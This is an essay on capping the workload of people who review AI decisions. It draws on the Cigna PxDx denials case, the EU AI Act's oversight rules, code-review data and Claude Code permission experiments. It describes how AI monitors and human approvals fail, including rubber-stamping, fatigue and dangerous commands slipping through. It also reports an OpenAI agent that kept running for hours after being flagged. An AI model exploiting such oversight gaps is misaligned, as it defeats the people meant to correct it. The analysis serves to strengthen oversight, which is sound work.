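The California plaintiffs alleged that their health plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software and signed the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plain language of such a plan does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

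He also considered a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves.

This is the closest any of these rules has come to a minimum review time, but the order doesn't set one. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and he had to decide only whether 1.2 seconds could be enough, not whether 30 seconds or five minutes would be. The order makes clear that an insurer can't defend a signature with no review behind it, but it doesn't establish how many claims an insurer may give a doctor in a day.

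The judge dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that PxDx had not been used on the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated that patients receive a separate letter when PxDx leads to a denial, and the company had no such letters for these three. The three plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

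A patient can see that an insurer has refused a claim, but not how long anyone looked at it. For that she depends on the insurer's records, as a CLIA inspector depends on a laboratory's logs, and she usually has to sue to get them. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the schedule proposed there, the plaintiffs will ask the court on 29 October to let the case proceed as a class action, and Cigna will reply in January. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

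### State laws on coverage decisions

California has since added rules for software to the same part of its health code. Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies to health plans that use artificial intelligence, an algorithm or another software tool to review whether care is necessary. The tool may not refuse care on medical grounds. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision, taking into account the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

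California's law covers other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer gains little by arguing about what to call its program. In the Cigna case, the company maintains that PxDx only matches codes and involves no AI, and in its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm". A law limited to AI might not cover a simple matching program, although a doctor can approve that program's output just as thoughtlessly.

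The law sets neither a minimum time per case nor a maximum number of cases. It implies some minimum time, since a doctor must read a patient's history to consider it, but that time will vary with the record. To show a breach, a regulator would need evidence of how the doctor handled particular cases, whereas a CLIA inspector can find one by dividing the number of slides by the number of hours.

Maryland's rules have a similar gap. State law requires an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate each case. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors would find it hard to comply if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. That reading is sensible, but it applies most clearly to doctors who do no review at all. A doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds may be doing little better, and would be much harder to catch.

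### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed of these rules on human oversight. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 covers how a company must design such a system, and Article 26 covers the duties of the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output when necessary, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

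Awareness is probably the weakest protection against haste. The screeners in Indianapolis knew that their fastest pace made them less careful, but they still had a target to meet. Someone with 500 loan applications to approve by the end of the day may understand automation bias but have no time to counter it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could reasonably argue that support includes enough time. But the article sets no maximum caseload, and it leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources for the oversight measures that the supplier has specified.

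A supplier could still set a workload limit in its instructions. Article 26 requires organisations to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, which have to describe the human oversight measures. If a supplier specified that one person should check no more than 100 cases a day, its customers would have to take that limit seriously. The Genius cap binds American laboratories in a similar way, but the FDA reviewed that figure before the device went on sale. A supplier choosing its own limit would have a commercial reason to set a high one or not to set one at all.

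Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from it.

A second check can prevent many false confirmations if the two people make independent mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five, together they would confirm only one in 25. But some pairs of faces look alike to everyone, so the real error rate would be higher, just as second readers in cytology often overlook the same difficult slides. The rule also doesn't stop an organisation from giving both people a thousand matches a day. If they hurry because each expects the other to catch any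 mistake, the second check will prevent fewer errors than this calculation assumes.

The Act makes rushed reviews easier to detect for these biometric systems. Article 12 requires their logs to record when each period of use started and ended and who verified the results. An auditor could use the logs to estimate how many matches a person confirmed per hour, without relying on the hours that person reported.

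The EU postponed these high-risk duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Software companies have already had to decide how much AI output their staff can check. Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which are sets of edits that a colleague can review and approve before they become part of the product. AI tools let programmers produce many more pull requests, but their colleagues have no more time to review them.

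*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a 12-month target in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing who had used AI tools and when. It estimated the effect of AI on output by comparing the change in each developer's work after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of them had stayed the same.

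Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide changes, the researchers attribute an increase of roughly 50 percent to AI. They are less sure of the size of the effect than its direction, because developers chose when to start using AI. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

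The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

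| What a human reviewer did | Share at the start | Share at the end | Number at the start | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50% | 50% | 50 | 155 |
| Did not review it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

(The shares are approximate, so the last column adds up to slightly more than 310.)

The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of these probably got an automated check, since the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. So people seem to have done about as much careful reviewing as before and handled the extra work with quick approvals and software.

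These counts understate how much reviewers had to read, because the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total number of pull requests, so trivial changes are a less likely explanation for why reviewers commented less.

There are more innocent explanations. An AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems, leaving the human nothing to add. An approval without comment can also follow a careful reading, and the data don't show how carefully the reviewer read. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was the company's decision rather than a sign that reviewers couldn't keep up.

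After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, with size taken into account. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to completion. These figures compare pull requests that draw on the same reviewers' time, so they don't contradict the decline. Reviewers can give AI-written code slightly more attention than other code while giving all code less than they did a year earlier.

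### Whether quality suffered

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged.

This is some reassurance for the company, but it is weak evidence that lighter review is safe. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and their share fell only because the total rose faster. A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault, and people who examine less of the code may notice fewer faults, at least until one causes trouble for a customer. The researchers had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, and they acknowledge that these could have worsened.

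They also did not measure how long anyone spent reading. They recorded the time between a first review and the completion of a pull request, but most of that time may be waiting. A study of reviewers' pace would have to time reviewers as they read the code, as the CDC timed cytotechnologists, and find out which faults they missed.

The company is also unusual because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use, and much of its code was new. Output rose much less in its older code, so a firm that mostly maintains old software might see a smaller increase in pull requests. But this company had every reason to prepare for the extra reviewing, and it still had too few people to keep up.

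The target counted only completed pull requests, so the company could meet it while human review declined. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. They do not propose a maximum number of changes per reviewer.

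## How a cap on AI reviewers could work, and the case against it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations running AI agents set a maximum workload for each reviewer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. The maximum would depend on how risky the reviewed actions are. Under the recommendation, an organisation whose work exceeds the maximum should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The advice isn't binding and doesn't include a specific limit.

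CLIA offers a more detailed model, but its slide limit relies on features of cytology that AI oversight often lacks.

### What made the slide cap workable

Pap slides are easy to count, and most take roughly the same amount of work. The laboratory records who read each one. The number of slides depends on how many women come for tests, so a laboratory can't produce ten times as many by buying faster equipment. Later biopsies reveal some errors, and an inspector can check the logs and reread the slides.

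The table applies these conditions to doctors who sign an insurer's denials, moderators who check content that software has flagged as harmful, and people who approve an agent's actions. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Condition | Insurance denials | Flagged content | An agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable, fairly uniform item | Mostly, though medical records vary in length | Partly, since a short comment and a long video each count as one | Poorly, since one command can do almost anything |
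| Identifiable reviewer | Yes, if a licensed doctor must sign | Usually, from the moderator's account | Often just the user |
| Volume limited from outside | Partly, by the number of claims | Weakly, since the software's settings decide what it flags | No |
| Errors that surface later | Some, on appeal | Some, through appeals and complaints | Some, if the damage is visible |
| Inspector | Insurance regulators | Depends on the country | Usually none |

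Insurance denials are the closest case to cytology. Even there, the insurer has some control over the volume, because it can add another test to the list its software checks, as Cigna considered doing.

Software can flag far more content than people can read. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses software to monitor its own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this software flags roughly 100,000 records of the agents' work a week and that people review about 50 of them. Other software filters and summarises the flags first. A workload cap might help the people who read those 50 records, but it would do nothing about the rest.

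There is also no test like a biopsy to settle whether a post was harmful or a command too risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and rate 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers probably disagree about such cases too. It is hard to set a personal limit based on someone's errors if reviewers disagree about what counts as an error.

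The slide-cap model fits agent actions worst. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks permission to run a script called setup.py. The request is one short line, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A user could approve it in a second or spend an hour reading the script, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of her work.

### A cap on the CLIA pattern

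The following hypothetical design adapts CLIA's rules to an organisation whose staff the law requires to review certain AI decisions, such as an insurer's denials.

The unit would be one decision about one person, however many pages the file has. A routine check could count as half a unit and an escalated case, which needs a full reading of the file, as one and a half. These are the FDA's weights for imaged slides, and an organisation could replace them with its own by timing reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes that patent offices, courts and scientific journals count features such as pages and references, then use their records to estimate how much review time each one adds. But records of hurried reviews would produce weights that are too low, so the organisation should time people who have no queue waiting.

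As under CLIA, the daily limit would be prorated by the hours spent reviewing. Software can log those hours, as it could for digital slides, but a file can be open without anyone reading it.

A supervisor would set each reviewer's personal limit from her measured errors, and would need to measure them at more than one workload, which CLIA doesn't require. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of the AI's errors at 60 units a day and 75 percent at 90 units. Her limit should be nearer 60. If she catches 75 percent at both workloads, a lower limit won't help, and she needs training or a different job.

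Reviewers would also need a lower cap when the AI system changes, at least until someone has measured their errors again. Hologic similarly suggests that laboratories consider having a second person re-review some cases when a screener starts using Genius.

The organisation would record who reviewed each item, what the AI recommended and what the reviewer decided. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also record when a defect in the AI's work was found, and whether a person had reviewed that work. An insurer could similarly link every successful appeal to the doctor who signed the denial.

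Finally, a second reviewer would re-examine a tenth of the decisions in which the first had accepted the AI's recommendation, without knowing that the first had accepted it. Accepted recommendations correspond to a screener's negative slides, since nobody would otherwise look at them again. These second reviews would count toward the second reviewer's limit.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's AI system produces 3,000 decisions a day, and each reviewer may handle 90 units in an eight-hour day. That allows about 2.7 minutes for a routine item and 8 minutes for an escalated one. The FDA's weights for slides correspond to 2.4 and 7.2 minutes, according to Gutierrez.

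| | Routine items (0.5) | Escalated items (1.5) | Total units | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2,400 | 600 | 2,100 | 24 |
| Escalations double | 1,800 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 30 |
| AI output grows tenfold | 24,000 | 6,000 | 21,000 | 234 |

On an ordinary day the company needs 2,100 ÷ 90 = 23.3 reviewers, so it employs 24. They can handle 2,160 units, which is enough for 660 escalations among the 3,000 items. If 1,200 items need a closer look, 540 of them won't get one that day unless the company hires six more people or leaves other items unreviewed. Even if the manager never tells anyone to escalate less, reviewers will see the queue growing and may decide that a doubtful item is probably fine, as a screener can with a doubtful cell.

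A flat weight of 0.7 units per item would remove the effect on each reviewer's count, but escalated items would still take longer. The company could instead compare how often each reviewer escalates on busy and quiet days, and investigate any drop on busy days.

How well a cap works also depends on what happens to items that nobody reaches by the end of the day. An insurer could pay unreviewed claims, which would give it a reason to employ enough doctors. An AI agent could wait for permission. Flagged content has no harmless default, because leaving a post up may hurt its readers and taking it down may be unfair to its author.

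If the AI's output grows tenfold, to 30,000 decisions a day, the company could hire 210 more reviewers. It could instead limit the AI to about 3,085 decisions a day, the most that 24 people can check if the escalation rate stays the same. Or it could let the AI make all 30,000 decisions and review a sample of about 10 percent.

Sampling is by far the cheapest option, but it leaves most errors uncorrected. If 1 percent of the 30,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 3,085 will include about 31 of the 300 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of those will correct about 25 and leave 275. The company can use the sample to estimate roughly how often its AI is wrong, but this does little for the people affected by the remaining errors. Reviewing the riskiest decisions instead would catch more errors, provided that the software can identify them.

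Hiring may also fail to keep up for long. Naito calculates that if total review work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. He also shows that a cap protects reviewers but does not control the queue, which grows without limit if work keeps arriving faster than they can finish it.

### Is the number arbitrary?

Nobody knows whether 90 units is the right limit, just as nobody knew whether 100 slides was. The best reply is that even an imprecise limit can stop the worst practices. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have exceeded any limit a regulator might plausibly choose. An organisation could then refine the limit by plotting errors against workload and setting it below the point where errors start to rise, as Naito recommends.

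There is some evidence outside cytology that heavier workloads lead to worse reviews. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment on the company's programming agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

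This fits the idea that people stop paying attention after many approvals. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people, and those who got past 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the start. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in what they showed.

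Even if the number of requests caused the whole decline, a limit of 50 would only keep detection nearer to 17 percent. Most testers missed the dangerous command even when they were fresh, so the exact limit matters less, since no cap on approvals would have made them good reviewers.

Turan's simulation shows how a cap could help if reviewers start out reliable. He assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 actions and then gets steadily worse. When the software sent her every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42 percent when it sent her only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, because she was less tired when she reached the dangerous ones. The benefit follows from the assumption about fatigue, so the simulation isn't evidence about real people, but it illustrates how asking someone to review more can make the whole system less safe.

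### Careful pace, careless review

A reviewer with plenty of time can still accept whatever the AI suggests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors when they saw a long list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. If people miss errors because they don't understand what the agent did, giving them more time may not help much.

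*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone and would have to supervise the agent while it works. That takes more time per task, so it strengthens the case for limiting workload but makes it harder to decide what a cap should count.

The best reply is that a cap makes careful review possible but needs other rules to make it likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, a blind reading like the one in the Canadian method for Pap slides. It also proposes comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. This comparison would reveal reviewers who never override a system with a known error rate, and so aren't really reviewing it.

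A doctor who must read the file before seeing the AI's recommendation can't just agree with it. She will also take longer, so the organisation would have to give such reviews a higher weight when counting them toward the cap.

### When the maximum becomes the target

A manager may treat 90 units as a normal day's work, and reviewers may come to see that number as a quota, as the screeners in Indianapolis did with their targets.

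This objection is largely right, but employers also set targets when there is no cap, as Cigna did for its doctors. A cap at least limits how high the target can go. Maryland's ban on paying screeners by the slide would be worth copying.

### Unlike items, split items and bundles

A limit on the number of insurance files may be too strict for one doctor and too lenient for another, because one file may have two pages and another 200. Weighting the files can correct for some of this. Naito also suggests capping the total hours of review instead of the number of items. Reviewers would then finish fewer files on days when the files are long. But his proposal counts a file as finished only when someone has reviewed it to the required depth. A regulator would still have to check the depth, which a cap on items was supposed to avoid.

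Any count also encourages people to change what they count. In 2008 the European Patent Office introduced new fees for applications with many claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. Naito cites research showing that applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad. A company under a cap on AI reviews could similarly combine ten decisions into one item, or split an escalated case into two routine ones to reduce the count from 1.5 units to 1.

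For insurance denials, defining the unit as one decision about one patient's claim would prevent most of this bundling. The unit is harder to define for agents, and bundling their actions isn't always evasion. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. A plan with 40 steps would count as one item, but it may be easier to judge than 40 separate commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3 percent of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read it. Weighting plans by their length would therefore probably be better than forbidding them.

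### Where review is optional

The most serious objection is that a cap makes human review more expensive, and a company can respond by dropping it. Claude Code users had already begun skipping human review without any cap. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In August, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans.

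The users who still approve each action may not be exercising much judgement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on the experiences of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. A limit on approvals would interrupt these users' work, and many would probably turn off the approval requests.

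One reply is that dropping a bad review may do no harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so using both checks would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If that is typical, a cap on these approvals would protect a safeguard that hardly works. The result may not apply to programmers who are protecting their own code, or to subtler errors, but the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to keep the approval requests.

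The other reply is to cap only the reviews that the law requires. A California insurer can't leave medical refusals to software, so under a cap it would have to employ more doctors or approve more claims. Most patients would accept either, though both could raise premiums. A cap therefore looks much more promising for insurance denials than for an agent's commands.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

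An organisation could also hide known errors among the real items and count how many its reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto security officers' X-ray screens. They propose the same kind of test for AI companies, with the results going to the government. They found no published test of the staff who review these companies' safety flags, although Anthropic's experiment did something similar with users.

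Planted errors would provide much better evidence than CLIA's ten percent rescreen. By a standard calculation, it takes about 200 planted errors per reviewer to reliably tell one who catches 80 percent from one who catches 90. In the worked example, each reviewer handles 125 items a day, so if 2 percent contain planted errors, she will see 200 in about 80 working days. Over a longer period, rescreening might reveal only three of a typical Pap screener's misses.

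The test also has weaknesses. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, which may be unlike anything a tester would think of. Reviewers may be more alert if they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many errors they usually catch. A company that writes its own test can make it easy, so a regulator should supply at least some of the errors.

A regulator could go further and require a minimum detection rate, leaving each company to decide how many items its reviewers handle. Fast, accurate reviewers could then do more, and slow, inaccurate ones would no longer pass just because they stayed under a limit. This is better than a cap in principle, but it works only if people agree on the right answers. They might agree on whether a patient's file supports a denial, but often won't on whether a post is harmful.

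Reid and colleagues suggest a test that would make a cap less arbitrary. Reviewers with plenty of time first establish the correct answers for a set of past cases. The organisation then checks how many of the errors in those cases its staff catch at their normal workload. Repeating this at several workloads would show where detection starts to fall.

### Limiting the AI's output

The organisation could instead limit how much its AI produces. In the worked example, the limit would be about 128 decisions a day for each reviewer on duty. The limit has to depend on the number of reviewers, because a fixed limit on total output would let a company cut its staff, as the poultry rules let one inspector replace four on the same line.

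Software can enforce such a limit without relying on timesheets. A company can also reduce the review it needs by choosing its AI carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. For the two to be equally reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

The main obstacle is lost speed. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that around 80 percent of the time in sessions with Claude already goes to waiting for a person. A company that limits its AI's output gives up much of the speed it paid for, and its competitors may not set the same limit. Companies will probably accept such limits only where an error would be very damaging or a regulator requires them.

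An output limit also has to allow for sudden surges. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. People would presumably work faster in an emergency, but they can still be too slow. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. The software should therefore pause the agents automatically when the queue gets too long, and a person can decide later whether to restart them.
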